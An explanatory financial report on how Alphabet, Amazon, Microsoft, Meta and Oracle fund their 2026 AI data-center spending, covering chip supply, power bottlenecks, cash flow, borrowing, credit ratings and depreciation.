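Google doesn't keep all the TPUs that Broadcom ships. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's inventory, which includes the TPU systems it sells to other companies, grew from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion at the end of September. Broadcom's shipments are therefore a poor measure of what Alphabet's own $51.4 billion of capital spending bought.

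Amazon designs an AI accelerator called Trainium and a CPU called Graviton. It said that customers saved more than $2 billion in the third quarter by using them, and that Graviton gives 30–40% more performance for the price than the alternatives. These are Amazon's own figures, and they measure customers' savings on cloud bills rather than Amazon's savings on its own purchases. But Amazon would struggle to offer such prices for long if the chips were expensive to supply.

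Developers also have to be willing to switch. Most write AI programs with PyTorch, a software toolkit, and Amazon has just released a free tool that lets them run existing PyTorch programs on Trainium without rewriting them. Amazon plans to sell Trainium chips outside AWS from late 2027. Some of its chips would then count as inventory, as Alphabet's already do.

Microsoft still relies heavily on Nvidia and also buys from AMD, a rival chip designer. Microsoft says its own accelerator, Maia 200, produces up to 1.7 times as many tokens (the fragments of text that a language model processes) per watt in some of its products. It expects the next version, Maia 300, to produce 40% more tokens per watt than leading GPU systems. Even at the same price, a more efficient chip is worth having because a site with a fixed power supply can do more work with it.

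Custom chips also make the companies' spending harder to compare. A dollar of Alphabet's capital spending may buy more computing power than a dollar spent on Nvidia's chips, so a company that spends more does not necessarily get more capacity.

AI has also increased demand for ordinary processors, or CPUs. Jassy said that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, call on other software that runs mostly on CPUs. Much of the computing for reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model learns from the results of its attempts, also runs mostly on CPUs. Hood said that CPUs and GPUs would be a main cause of Microsoft's faster spending in the first half of 2027.

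### How much computing power this adds

Because AI chips differ so much, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total sold worldwide at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. These chips would need over 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The count relies on financial reports and analysts' estimates, since chip companies rarely publish exact sales.

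The total has grown quickly since then. In the third quarter alone, Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s, or about an eighth of the January total. By July, Epoch AI put the power use of AI computing at tens of gigawatts, comparable to that of New York State.

The computing power sold each quarter now doubles about every nine months. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it grew roughly sixfold. Some signs point to a further slowdown since 2024, but Epoch AI did not find them statistically significant. They may reflect a gap between generations of chips, because Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July. Microsoft had received its first Rubin chips by late October.

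Amazon's Andy Jassy said AWS installs an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds. That would be around 570,000 in a quarter, fewer than the number of TPUs Broadcom shipped. The two counts are a poor measure of relative computing power, because one accelerator can be several times as powerful as another.

At Epoch AI's estimated cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, the $200 billion that the five companies spent in the quarter, excluding Amazon's other businesses, would buy roughly 4.6 gigawatts, or about 4 if prices were 15% higher. Epoch AI estimated that the servers at Colossus 2, the largest AI data center operating in September 2026, could use 946 megawatts, so one quarter's spending would pay for four or five sites of that size. The real addition is smaller, because some of the money replaces old equipment or buys ordinary cloud servers, which Epoch AI's estimate doesn't cover.

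Individual sites are growing even faster than chip sales. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled every seven months, more than tripling each year. Larger sites make it easier to train a model on many chips at once, but they need a very large power supply in one place.

### Why capacity arrives later than the money

A data center needs chips, memory, a building and power, and a shortage of any one can leave the others idle. Epoch AI expected the first phase of Meta's very large Hyperion site to open in January 2028, so spending on it adds no working capacity before then.

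The International Energy Agency (IEA) found in its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 that grid-connection delays and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment were holding back growth, Asianet Newsable reported.

Chip packaging joins a processor to its fast memory on a shared base with very dense wiring. It needs specialized production lines, so finished processors can wait for packaging even when the foundry has made enough of them. The fast memory comes in stacks that are difficult to make, and the companies that produce them also supply ordinary memory for servers and PCs. When these companies devote more of their factories to AI, they have less capacity for ordinary memory, and a new memory factory takes years to build.

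Power equipment has long delivery times as well. Large transformers are often made to order, and utilities need them for their own networks. Some developers try to avoid waiting for a grid connection by building power plants beside their data centers, but these plants need turbines. Rasgon described utility-scale power as a key bottleneck even as turbine makers Siemens Energy and GE Vernova increased production.

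A grid connection can be the hardest part to speed up, because the local grid may need new lines and substations before it can serve a large site. The IEA found that planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceeded what the local grids could support, and it did not expect all of them to go ahead.

The IEA projected that data centers worldwide would use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from about 485 in 2025. That increase equals a constant draw of about 59 gigawatts, or an average of about 12 gigawatts more each year. At $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, the five companies' current rate of spending, excluding Amazon's other businesses, would pay for about 27 gigawatts a year.

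Several things narrow this gap. Data centers rarely use all their available power, equipment now costs more than Epoch AI assumed, and some purchases replace older machines that were already using electricity. But the five companies are only part of the world's data-center industry. If they keep spending at this rate, they will probably either need more power than the IEA expects or own equipment they cannot fully use.

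The companies still report shortages. Microsoft expected in April to be short of capacity until at least the end of 2026, and in October it said that demand still exceeded supply. Alphabet said in July that AI computing was still in short supply and that demand was growing faster than its investment (Tu, 2026, *Google raises capex outlook as compute demand stays tight, boosting Foxconn*). Amazon CEO Andy Jassy said that customers take AWS's new capacity almost as soon as it is ready.

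Prices are better evidence of demand than the companies' own descriptions, because companies with budgets this large have an interest in calling demand strong. AWS now charges more for short-term use of its previous generation of Trainium than it did in the first half of the year, even though computing equipment normally loses value when a newer model appears. Hood also pointed to prices in the spot market, where companies rent computing capacity at short notice, as a sign of scarcity.

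Some new capacity comes from better use of existing equipment. Microsoft increased the amount of work its servers do for Copilot, its AI assistant, by more than 50% in one quarter, and found unused CPU capacity. In its largest regions, it also began using Nvidia's GB300 systems about 20% sooner after delivery. Such improvements add little to capital spending and can take effect within weeks, while a new site may wait years for its grid connection.

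## How the spending is paid for

In the latest quarter, the five companies spent $31.8 billion more on property and equipment than they generated in operating cash flow. A year earlier, they had $61.4 billion left over after this spending. PYMNTS found that only Microsoft covered its latest spending from operating cash flow.

| Company | Operating cash flow ($ billion) | Purchases ($ billion) | Left over ($ billion) |
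|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 58.0 | 39.4 | +18.6 |
| Oracle | 23.1 | 28.5 | −5.4 |
| Alphabet | 42.3 | 51.4 | −9.1 |
| Amazon and Meta | about 75 | about 111 | about −36 |
| Total | 198.6 | 230.4 | −31.8 |

Oracle's figures come from Oracle (2026), and Microsoft's and Alphabet's come from *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026). Subtracting these from PYMNTS's totals gives the row for Amazon and Meta. Both had negative free cash flow in the quarter, according to Fitzgerald. Amazon's shortfall was probably much larger than Meta's. Over the first nine months of 2026, Amazon's purchases exceeded its operating cash flow by $61.8 billion, while Meta had $13.8 billion left over, according to figures from the research firm GlobalData cited in *Big Tech debt-driven AI race tests investor confindence* (Gibson, 2026).

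The $31.8 billion shortfall understates how much money the companies had to find, because it subtracts Microsoft's surplus, which the other four cannot spend. Those four had a combined shortfall of about $50 billion.

Alphabet's shortfall was partly a matter of timing. Its operating cash flow fell 13% even though its operating income rose 30%. Unpaid customer bills, taxes, inventories of its TPU systems and similar items absorbed $17.4 billion of cash, according to Rijo, after adding $3.8 billion a year earlier. If these items had netted out to zero, Alphabet would have generated $59.7 billion, enough to cover its purchases. But its forecast implies purchases of $63–73 billion in the last quarter of the year, which would exceed even that amount.

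### How quickly the surplus disappeared

Over the first nine months of 2026, the five companies spent $556.9 billion and their operations brought in $542.9 billion, a deficit of $14 billion, according to Ehsan. In the same months of 2025 they had a surplus of $143.5 billion. Their capital spending had never exceeded their operating cash flow before, in data going back to 2011.

The companies' own figures are consistent with this total. Alphabet had a nine-month deficit of $4.8 billion, and Oracle's cash flow statements show a deficit of $18.8 billion for the three quarters to August. Adding GlobalData's figures for Amazon and Meta brings the combined deficit to about $72 billion. For the total to be right, Microsoft must have had a surplus of about $58 billion. It had $18.6 billion left over in the latest quarter, and an average of $19.5 billion in each of the previous two would make up the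 rest. GlobalData's list is misleading because it gives one quarter's figures for Microsoft and Oracle but nine months' figures for the others.

Over twelve months, the result is positive. Fitzgerald puts the free cash flow of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $62.4 billion, down 70% from a year earlier. Oracle's was −$28.7 billion, which leaves about $34 billion for the five. Subtracting the shorter periods from the longer ones shows when the money went:

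| Period | Free cash flow of the five companies ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | about +48 |
| January–June 2026 | about +18 |
| July–September 2026 | −31.8 |

The nine-month deficit therefore arose entirely in the latest quarter. The twelve-month figure still looks healthy mainly because it includes the last quarter of 2025. It will fall sharply when that quarter drops out, unless the last quarter of 2026 is just as strong.

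That seems unlikely. The companies' forecasts imply spending of roughly $225–250 billion in the last three months of 2026, about as much as in the latest quarter. Amazon's share is uncertain. It had spent $175.7 billion by September and still forecasts about $220 billion for the year, so its purchases would have to fall from about $77 billion in the third quarter to about $44 billion in the fourth. In 2025 it spent well over its initial forecast. Holiday sales should help Amazon pay for its spending. Its operations brought in about $54 billion in cash in the last quarter of 2025, almost a third of the total for the twelve months to September 2026.

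### Cash reserves and share buybacks

Oracle's accounts show how savings, new shares and other sources of money fit together:

| Oracle, June–August 2026 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Operating cash flow, excluding certain advance payments | +11.7 |
| Advance payments from customers | +11.4 |
| Capital expenditure | −28.5 |
| Sale of new shares | +19.9 |
| Repayment of debt | −4.2 |
| Dividends | −1.6 |
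| Other items | −1.1 |
| Change in cash | +7.6 |

Oracle started the quarter with $31.3 billion in cash and ended it with more. Without the share sale and the advance payments, it would have ended with less than $8 billion.

Alphabet raised $41.1 billion from bonds and new shares, more than four times its shortfall, so it did not need its reserves either. It could use the remaining money to repay old debt, pay dividends, invest in other companies or prepare for the larger bills it expects.

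Cutting share buybacks freed up more cash. In a buyback, a company buys its own shares from investors, which raises the earnings on each remaining share. Buybacks are easy to cut because no contract requires a company to continue them. The five companies spent $13.6 billion on buybacks in the first nine months of 2026, down 83% from $81.8 billion a year earlier, according to Ehsan. Alphabet has bought back no shares this year. Microsoft reduced its buybacks from $5.7 billion to $4.4 billion in the latest quarter, although it could have afforded more.

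| First nine months | 2025 ($ billion) | 2026 ($ billion) | Change ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | about 422 | 542.9 | +121 |
| Capital spending | about 279 | 556.9 | +278 |
| Buybacks | 81.8 | 13.6 | −68 |
| Dividends | 33.9 | 37.0 | +3 |
| Left after all of these | about 28 | −64.6 | −92 |

The 2025 figures marked "about" follow from Ehsan's finding that payouts to shareholders fell from 27.4% of operating cash flow to 9.3%.

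Growth in the companies' own businesses paid for about 43% of the extra capital spending, and the cut in buybacks paid for about a quarter. The remaining third came from investors and from money the companies would otherwise have saved. The companies cannot make another buyback cut on a similar scale, because they have only $13.6 billion of buybacks left. They could reduce dividends, but shareholders tend to take a dividend cut as a sign of trouble.

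Buybacks previously also offset the shares that technology companies give their staff as pay. Alphabet's stock-based pay was $8.6 billion in the latest quarter. This pay uses no cash, so it does not reduce operating cash flow, but it adds to the number of shares. When a company stops buying shares back, existing shareholders in effect help pay the wages, because each of their shares represents a smaller part of the company.

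### Bonds

A bond is a loan that investors can trade. The company pays a fixed rate of interest and repays the full amount on a set date. The five companies sold $182 billion of bonds in the United States from January through October 2026, compared with $93.3 billion in all of 2025 and less than $17 billion in 2024 (Atkins, 2026, *Microsoft Returns to the Bond Market to Fuel Massive Capital Spending Plans*). Amazon made the largest single sale, of $37 billion in March, and sold another €14.5 billion of bonds overseas the same week. Alphabet raised $28.7 billion from bonds in the third quarter.

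These borrowing totals are gross, so they include debt that replaces older debt. Even so, the companies borrowed far more than the $64.6 billion they were short after payouts. They seem to be raising money well before they need it.

Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds on October 29, its first sale in dollars since 2017. *Storslam för Microsoft* (Söderlund, 2026) reports that investors ordered more than four times as much as the company offered. The day before the sale, Microsoft had reported a quarter in which it had $18.6 billion left over, but it expects capital spending to exceed $50 billion in the current quarter and will use some of the surplus for that.

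The interest is small compared with the companies' earnings. At the 5.55% that Microsoft pays on its new ten-year bonds, $182 billion of debt would cost about $10 billion a year. The five companies' operations brought in more than 50 times that in nine months. Interest would become a burden only if they borrowed at this pace for many years or had to pay much higher rates, as Oracle already does.

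### New shares

A company never has to repay the money it raises by selling shares, but its existing shareholders end up owning a smaller part of it. Alphabet raised $12.4 billion this way in the third quarter, less than 0.4% of its market value of about $3.5 trillion.

Oracle raised $19.9 billion between June and August through an at-the-market program, in which a company gradually sells new shares at the current market price. On November 2 it announced it would sell another $10 billion of shares, along with $10 billion of bonds. It sold 86.2 million shares at $116 each, 11.2% below the previous Friday's closing price, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Prices $20 Billion in Stock and Senior Notes* (2026). The two share sales came to about 8% of Oracle's market value on November 2.

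Oracle promised to raise no more than $20 billion from investors through fiscal 2030, and its share price jumped by 10.7%. Five days later, it used up the whole allowance at once. Its shares closed on November 2 17.5% below their level on the day of the promise, although Ehsan (2026) notes in *5 Days After Promising to Limit Fundraising, Oracle Hit the Limit* that part of that fall came before the fundraising was announced. Oracle's finance chief, Hilary Maxson, said this was the last money Oracle would need for this round of building.

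Oracle has underestimated its needs before. In February it planned to raise $45–50 billion in 2026, but that month's $25 billion bond sale, the summer's share sales and the November offerings add up to $65 billion.

Companies that can borrow cheaply have good reason to prefer bonds to new shares. Ehsan reports that Mark Schilsky, a technology specialist at JPMorgan, said investors care far more about earnings per share than about free cash flow. Issuing shares reduces earnings per share immediately, while a bond reduces earnings only by the interest on it.

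### Advance payments from customers

Oracle's customers paid it $11.4 billion in advance during the quarter, almost half of its operating cash flow. GPUs that customers either prepaid for or supplied themselves accounted for $75 billion of its large AI contracts by the end of fiscal 2026, which reduced the amount Oracle had to raise from investors.

An advance payment is similar to a loan from the customer, and companies account for it partly as one. Suppose a customer pays $100 today for computing that it will receive in two years, and the interest rate is 5%. Each year the company adds interest to what it owes the customer, and it records about $110 of revenue when it provides the computing. But the full $100 counts as operating cash flow when the customer pays.

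Without these payments, Oracle's "record" operating cash flow, up 184% on the year, would still have risen 44%, to $11.7 billion. Its shortfall would have been $16.8 billion instead of $5.4 billion, and the five companies' combined shortfall would have been about $43 billion.

The payments give Oracle cash and transfer some of the risk to customers. If an AI developer has paid for its own chips and then runs into trouble, Oracle loses less than if Oracle had borrowed to buy them. The disadvantage is that Oracle will later have to provide computing when it has already spent the cash it received for it. Oracle's "other non-current liabilities" rose by $12 billion in the quarter, which suggests that most of the computing is due more than a year later.

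Suppliers can also provide credit. Oracle, for example, sometimes defers payment to the manufacturers that build much of its cloud equipment. These arrangements brought in a net $3.3 billion in fiscal 2026, but in the latest quarter Oracle repaid $0.8 billion more than it received.

### Joint ventures and leases

A company can also rent a building that someone else owns. Meta will do this with its joint projects in Louisiana and Texas, where outside investors are to pay $32.8 billion of the $41 billion cost. It will start renting in Texas in 2028 and in Louisiana in 2029, according to Fitzgerald.

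If Meta built the sites alone, all $41 billion would count as its capital spending, and any money it borrowed for them would be its own debt. In a joint venture, a separate company owns the buildings and can borrow against the rent it expects. A minority owner does not normally add the venture's debt to its own balance sheet. Meta will generally record its obligation to pay rent as a liability only when each lease begins.

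The rent has to give investors a return, and they will probably want more than the interest on Meta's own bonds. In exchange, Meta keeps $32.8 billion for other uses and shares the risk that the buildings end up worth less than they cost.

The usual debt figures leave out such obligations, which critics call hidden debt, but the companies disclose many of them in the notes to their accounts. Alphabet reported $152 billion of leases that had not begun and similar obligations as of the end of September. Moody's counted $662 billion of leases that the five companies had yet to start at the end of 2025. That is about 20 times the outside money in Meta's two projects, so ordinary leases are a much larger part of the problem than the joint ventures.

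A company's total debt depends heavily on whether leases are counted. Oracle's balance sheet showed $125.3 billion of borrowings at the end of August, while Ehsan puts its total debt at $169 billion, which presumably includes leases.

### What lenders charge

The best measure of how risky lenders consider a company is its spread, the extra interest the company pays to borrow compared with the US government. Lenders quote spreads in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. Microsoft and Oracle sold bonds within a week of each other, so their spreads are easy to compare.

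| Time to repayment | Microsoft, October 2026 | Oracle, November 2026 | Oracle, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 45 | 275 | 115 |
| About 10 years | 65 | 310 | 145 |
| 20 years | – | 335 | 170 |
| 30 years | 95 | – | – |

Oracle pays 8% on its ten-year bonds and Microsoft pays 5.55%, a difference of $245 million a year on $10 billion of debt. Oracle's spreads have at least roughly doubled in nine months.

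Lenders have barely changed their view of Microsoft. In 2017, before the AI boom, its ten-year bonds paid 85 basis points more than government bonds. That spread is now smaller, and the coupon is higher only because interest rates in general have risen. Lenders have shown slight signs of caution, though. The spread on one of Microsoft's older bonds widened by about 15 basis points in October, and the new bonds lost a little value on their first day of trading, after disappointing news from Amazon and Intel.

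Rating agencies draw the same distinction. They grade companies from AAA down to D by the risk that lenders won't get their money back, and call anything below BBB− speculative, or "junk". Many pension funds and insurers limit how much junk they hold, so a company that falls below BBB− can lose many of its lenders at once. Microsoft has the top grade, with a stable outlook. Moody's confirmed the grade in August, citing the company's relationship with OpenAI and its wide range of products.

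Oracle's three ratings are close to the line:

| Agency | Rating | Outlook | Steps above junk |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P | BBB− | Stable | 1 |
| Fitch | BBB | Stable | 2 |
| Moody's | Baa2 (equivalent to BBB) | Negative | 2 |

Moody's puts Oracle's debt at more than four times its yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization (EBITDA), according to Eastmoney's *穆迪确认甲骨文“Baa2”高级无担保债务评级 维持负面展望* (2026). Moody's expects Oracle's AI building program could cost more than $500 billion, including chips and leased sites, and is concerned about how much of that depends on OpenAI, Oracle's largest AI customer. It gives Oracle's free cash flow for the year to August as −$35 billion, compared with −$28.7 billion in Oracle's accounts. The difference is about a year's dividends, so Moody's probably subtracts those too.

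Fitch is less worried about Oracle and expects its revenue to exceed $180 billion in 2029, capital spending to fall considerably in fiscal 2029 and 2030, and free cash flow to turn clearly positive in fiscal 2029, according to Eastmoney's *惠誉确认甲骨文“BBB”发行人评级* (2026). Oracle's debts also fall due gradually, with the last due in 2066.

S&P lowered Oracle's credit rating in July. By then, investors were already pricing Oracle's debt closer to junk, according to *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade* (Stanciuc, 2026). S&P acknowledged that Oracle's finances did not currently meet the standard for investment grade. It kept the company at investment grade because it expects the AI contracts to bring in cash from their third year.

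Kevin Koharki, an accounting professor at Purdue University, finds S&P's forecasts for Oracle inconsistent. His main objection in *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call* (2026) is that S&P forecasts Oracle's debt to grow by 412% between 2022 and 2028 but its interest costs by only 271%. Oracle would have to pay a lower average rate while its finances got worse. Some of the difference may be harmless, since companies can add interest on construction loans to the cost of a building instead of recording it as an expense. But Oracle's latest interest bill is about 4.5% a year of its borrowings, and the November bonds cost an average of 7.8%. Its average rate is likely to rise as it replaces old debt with new.

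S&P raised its forecast of Oracle's 2027 capital spending from $60 billion to $95 billion after talking to the company. According to Koharki, S&P could lower Oracle's rating again if the company doesn't generate positive free cash flow in 2028.

The prices of credit default swaps, which insure lenders against default, imply a higher risk that Oracle will default than any of the agencies' ratings do. *AI Patient Zero* (Dubitsky, 2026) reports that insuring $100 of Oracle's debt cost about $3 a year (300 basis points) on November 12, up from less than 60 cents twelve months before. If lenders would recover 40% of their money after a default, as is usually assumed, that price implies a 5% chance of default each year. The true chance is probably lower, because sellers of insurance want a profit for taking the risk.

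Dubitsky argues that Oracle deserves a rating six steps lower, deep in junk, and puts its debt at 9.3 times earnings. The gap between that and the Moody's figure shows how much the ratio depends on which obligations count as debt. An $18 billion loan for an Oracle data center in New Mexico reportedly traded at 90 cents on the dollar, which suggests lenders have real doubts, though a loan they expected to fail would trade far lower.

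### Whether the companies have to borrow

PYMNTS argues that raising money is a funding decision and not in itself evidence of financial strain. That is clearly true of Microsoft, whose $25 billion of new debt equals less than six weeks of its operating cash flow. Robert Schiffman, a credit analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, expects the company to be able to borrow at least that much while maintaining its AI investment and payouts, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft can fund more AI spending with debt, Robert Schiffman says* (2026).

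Alphabet is in a similar position, although a weaker one than a year ago. It had $19.7 billion of free cash flow over the past twelve months and chose to raise much more than it needed to cover its shortfall. If it could no longer raise money, cash from its operations would cover most of its current spending, but not the increase planned for the next quarter.

Amazon needs outside money or savings to build at its current pace. Over the twelve months to September, its operations brought in $168.3 billion, 29% more than a year earlier, but its free cash flow was −$42.4 billion, according to Amazon. "We can fund this plan," Andy Jassy told investors. The shortfall equals about three months of operating cash flow, so Amazon could probably borrow that much each year for several years. But it expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, so its operating cash flow would have to grow quickly to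 keep the shortfall from widening.

Meta's cash flow has only recently turned negative. Its forecast implies capital expenditure will rise from $34.9 billion in the third quarter to $49–59 billion in the fourth, so the next shortfall will probably be larger. Concerns about hidden debt apply more to Meta than to Microsoft, but the outside investors' $32.8 billion in Meta's two joint projects is less than Meta itself spent in the third quarter alone.

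Oracle has much less choice. Its borrowings equal about four years of operating cash flow, excluding the advance payments. Its cash and securities, together with the $20 billion it raised in November, come to about $57 billion. It expects to spend up to $70 billion of its own money on capital expenditure this fiscal year, with about $52 billion still to be spent. If operating cash flow, excluding the advance payments, stayed at $11.7 billion a quarter, Oracle would have about $28 billion left in May 2027 after paying dividends and the debt due within a year. If it only matched the same three quarters of the previous year, Oracle would have about $12 billion left.

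Oracle can therefore probably stay within its promised limit this fiscal year. The following year is harder to predict because Oracle expects capital spending to stay near its peak, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Oracle plans to raise US$20B through bonds and stock sales* (2026), and Fitch counts about $10 billion of debt falling due. The limit doesn't cover refinancing, supplier credit or advance payments, so Oracle could stay within it and still owe more. Without those sources of funding, Oracle would need its new data centers to start earning money on schedule.

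## When the spending reduces profits

In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon had the highest operating margin in its history, 13.9%, with operating income of $28.1 billion on sales of $201.9 billion. Yet it had a free cash outflow of $42.4 billion over the twelve months to September, up from $7.6 billion over the twelve months to June (Amazon, 2026).

Both results are possible because Amazon subtracts a server's full price from free cash flow when it pays for it, but subtracts depreciation from operating income gradually, starting when the server is in use. Most of the depreciation subtracted from its latest profits is therefore for equipment it bought in earlier years, when it spent much less.

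Amazon's mix of sales also helped. AWS earned about 39 cents of operating income on each dollar of sales, while the rest of the company earned less than 7 cents. AWS's share of sales rose from 18% to 23% in a year, which raised the company's average margin.

### From a purchase to a yearly charge

Companies usually depreciate equipment by the straight-line method, which charges the same amount every year:

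yearly charge = cost ÷ useful life

Take Alphabet's $51.4 billion of purchases in the latest quarter, split 65/35 between computing equipment and data centers. The equipment generally has a useful life of six years and the data centers 7 to 40 years, according to the earnings-call remarks that Fitzgerald quotes. With an assumed 25 years for the data centers, the calculation is:

- Servers and networking: $33.4 billion ÷ 6 = $5.6 billion a year
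- Data centers: $18.0 billion ÷ 25 = $0.7 billion a year

One quarter's spending adds about $6.3 billion a year to Alphabet's costs, or $1.6 billion a quarter. Data centers account for 35% of the spending but only 11% of the yearly cost, so that cost depends mainly on how long the equipment lasts.

| Assumed life of servers and networking | Yearly charge ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| 6 years | 6.3 |
| 5 years | 7.4 |
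| 4 years | 9.1 |
| 3 years | 11.9 |

The example assumes that all of Alphabet's spending went to technical infrastructure, that everything entered service at once, and that nothing has resale value at the end of its life. The life of the data centers has less effect on the total, which would be $6.0 billion at 40 years and $8.1 billion at 7 years.

In the same proportions, Amazon's purchases of about $77 billion would eventually add about $2.4 billion a quarter to its costs, less than a tenth of its latest operating income.

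Alphabet had operating income of $40.6 billion after subtracting $8.4 billion of depreciation. If it had instead subtracted the full $51.4 billion of its capital spending immediately, it would have had an operating loss of $2.4 billion.

### Assets under construction

Depreciation starts when an asset is ready for use. Until then, its cost stays in an account called construction in progress and doesn't reduce profit. Amazon (2026) reported $71.7 billion in this account at the end of 2025, up from $46.6 billion a year earlier. The increase equals about a fifth of what the company spent on property and equipment in 2025.

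Companies have good reason to keep the time between a chip's delivery and its first use short. Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said that the company tries to time chip deliveries to the completion of buildings, so that chips don't sit in a warehouse for months (Alphabet (2026)). An unused chip doesn't reduce reported profit, but it earns no revenue, and newer chips may outperform it before it is installed. If it sits for a year and then has a useful life of six years, Alphabet won't finish depreciating it until seven years after delivery.

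When Microsoft installs new GPUs faster, as it did in the latest quarter, it starts earning revenue from them and recording their depreciation sooner.

### How long the companies expect their assets to last

Accounting rules let each company estimate useful lives from its own experience. Amazon uses five to six years for servers and networking equipment and up to 40 years for buildings. It has changed its estimate for servers three times since 2022, according to filings collected in Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*.

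| From January | Change | Depreciation that year | Net result that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Servers from 4 to 5 years, networking from 5 to 6 | −$3.6 billion | +$2.8 billion |
| 2024 | Servers from 5 to 6 years | −$3.2 billion | +$2.5 billion |
| 2025 | Some servers and networking from 6 to 5 years | +$1.4 billion | −$1.0 billion |

Amazon attributed the 2022 change to better hardware, software and data-center designs, and the 2025 change to the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI. The cost of the 2025 change grew from $217 million in the first quarter of that year to about $500 million in the fourth as Amazon bought more equipment. In the month it shortened the useful life of some servers, Amazon also lengthened the useful life of some heavy equipment from 10 years to as much as 13.

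In July 2026, Microsoft raised the estimated useful life of its data centers and offices from 15 to 25 years, based on its operating history and how it expects to use them. Lair (2026) argues in *Big Tech Spent Over $1 Trillion on AI* that the change makes near-term earnings look better. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, expected only a "minimal benefit" to operating income in the current fiscal year.

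Lair is right about the direction of the effect, but it is probably small for a company of Microsoft's size. Spreading the cost of $100 billion of buildings over 25 years instead of 15 would reduce yearly depreciation from $6.7 billion to $4 billion. That $2.7 billion difference is less than 2% of the $155 billion of operating income that Microsoft reported for fiscal 2026.

The change has a larger effect on leases. A lease usually counts as a finance lease if it covers most of the building's life, which companies often define as at least 75%. A 15-year lease on a new data center covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year one. Microsoft can therefore treat more of its new leases as operating leases. It still has to pay the rent, all of which reduces operating income under an operating lease. Under a finance lease, part of the cost counts as interest, which companies subtract after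 operating income.

A longer estimated useful life postpones costs without reducing their total. Suppose a company buys a server for $60,000 and depreciates it over six years, at $10,000 a year. If the company decides after two years that the server will last only five years in total, it must spread the remaining $40,000 over three years, at about $13,300 a year. If it keeps the six-year estimate but scraps the server after four years, it must subtract the remaining $20,000 from its profit all at once.

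### How far depreciation has risen

Alphabet's depreciation was $8.4 billion in the latest quarter, up 49% from a year earlier, while its purchases rose 114%, according to Rijo. Full-year depreciation rose from about $15 billion in 2024 to $21 billion in 2025, and Ashkenazi warned that it would keep growing.

Much of the cost of the past year's purchases hasn't reduced profits yet. Alphabet spent $159.8 billion in the four quarters to September. At the useful lives in the earlier example, those purchases should eventually add $4.9 billion a quarter to depreciation, but quarterly depreciation has risen by only $2.8 billion over the year. Some of the gap comes from older servers that are now fully depreciated. The rest comes from equipment that arrived too late to count for a full quarter and buildings still under construction.

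Revenue has grown fast enough to hide the effect of rising depreciation on profits. Alphabet's depreciation rose from about 5.5% of revenue to 6.6%, but its operating income still grew 30% as revenue grew 25%. Google Cloud earned $11.1 billion, up from $3.6 billion a year earlier, on revenue of $30.7 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

AWS has absorbed a much larger increase:

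| First quarter | AWS sales ($ billion) | Depreciation and amortization ($ billion) | As a share of sales | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 25.0 | 2.8 | 11% | 37.6% |
| 2025 | 29.3 | 4.4 | 15% | 39.5% |
| 2026 | 37.6 | 7.3 | 19% | 37.7% |

In two years, AWS's depreciation and amortization (the equivalent charge for assets such as software) rose by eight cents per dollar of sales, while its operating margin barely moved. AWS must have reduced its other costs by about the same amount relative to sales. It can't do that indefinitely, since those other costs made up only 43% of sales by early 2026. Lair proposes a simple test: if depreciation grows faster than cloud revenue, margins will shrink. AWS's depreciation has grown faster than its sales for two years with little change in its margin, so the test works only when a company has run out of other savings.

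The spending is putting pressure on Microsoft's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of providing its products but before research, sales and administration. Gross profit grew 17% in the latest quarter, while revenue grew 19%. Operating expenses rose only 6%, so the operating margin still increased slightly, to 50%, according to Microsoft. In July the company expected its operating margin to fall by less than a percentage point over the fiscal year to June 2027.

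Meta has been much less successful at offsetting its costs. Lair reports that its operating margin fell from 43% to 31% in the second quarter of 2026, and that its finance chief, Susan Li, attributed the rise in expenses to depreciation, data-center running costs and rented cloud capacity. In the third quarter its revenue rose 26% while its operating profit fell 37%, which implies its margin halved from a year earlier. Depreciation is only part of the reason, but Meta has no large cloud business whose customers can start paying for new servers straight away.

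### How long AI chips last

These profits depend on the estimate that servers will last five or six years. Critics consider that too long for AI chips because Nvidia releases a new generation about once a year. A chip may still work after six years, but customers won't pay much for it if a new one does the same job for a fraction of the price.

The yearly gain of about 45% in computing power per dollar, implied by Epoch AI's figures, makes it possible to test the argument roughly. If the value of an old chip fell exactly in line with the cost of replacing its computing power, it would compare with the accounts like this:

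| Years after purchase | Value in the accounts (six-year life) | Value based on replacement cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 69% |
| 2 | 67% | 48% |
| 3 | 50% | 33% |
| 4 | 33% | 23% |
| 5 | 17% | 16% |
| 6 | 0% | 11% |

On these assumptions, it is reasonable to retire a chip after six years, but charging the same depreciation every year charges too little at the start. The accounts overstate the chip's value most in its second and third years. This matters more than usual now because spending has grown so quickly that most of the companies' AI chips are young.

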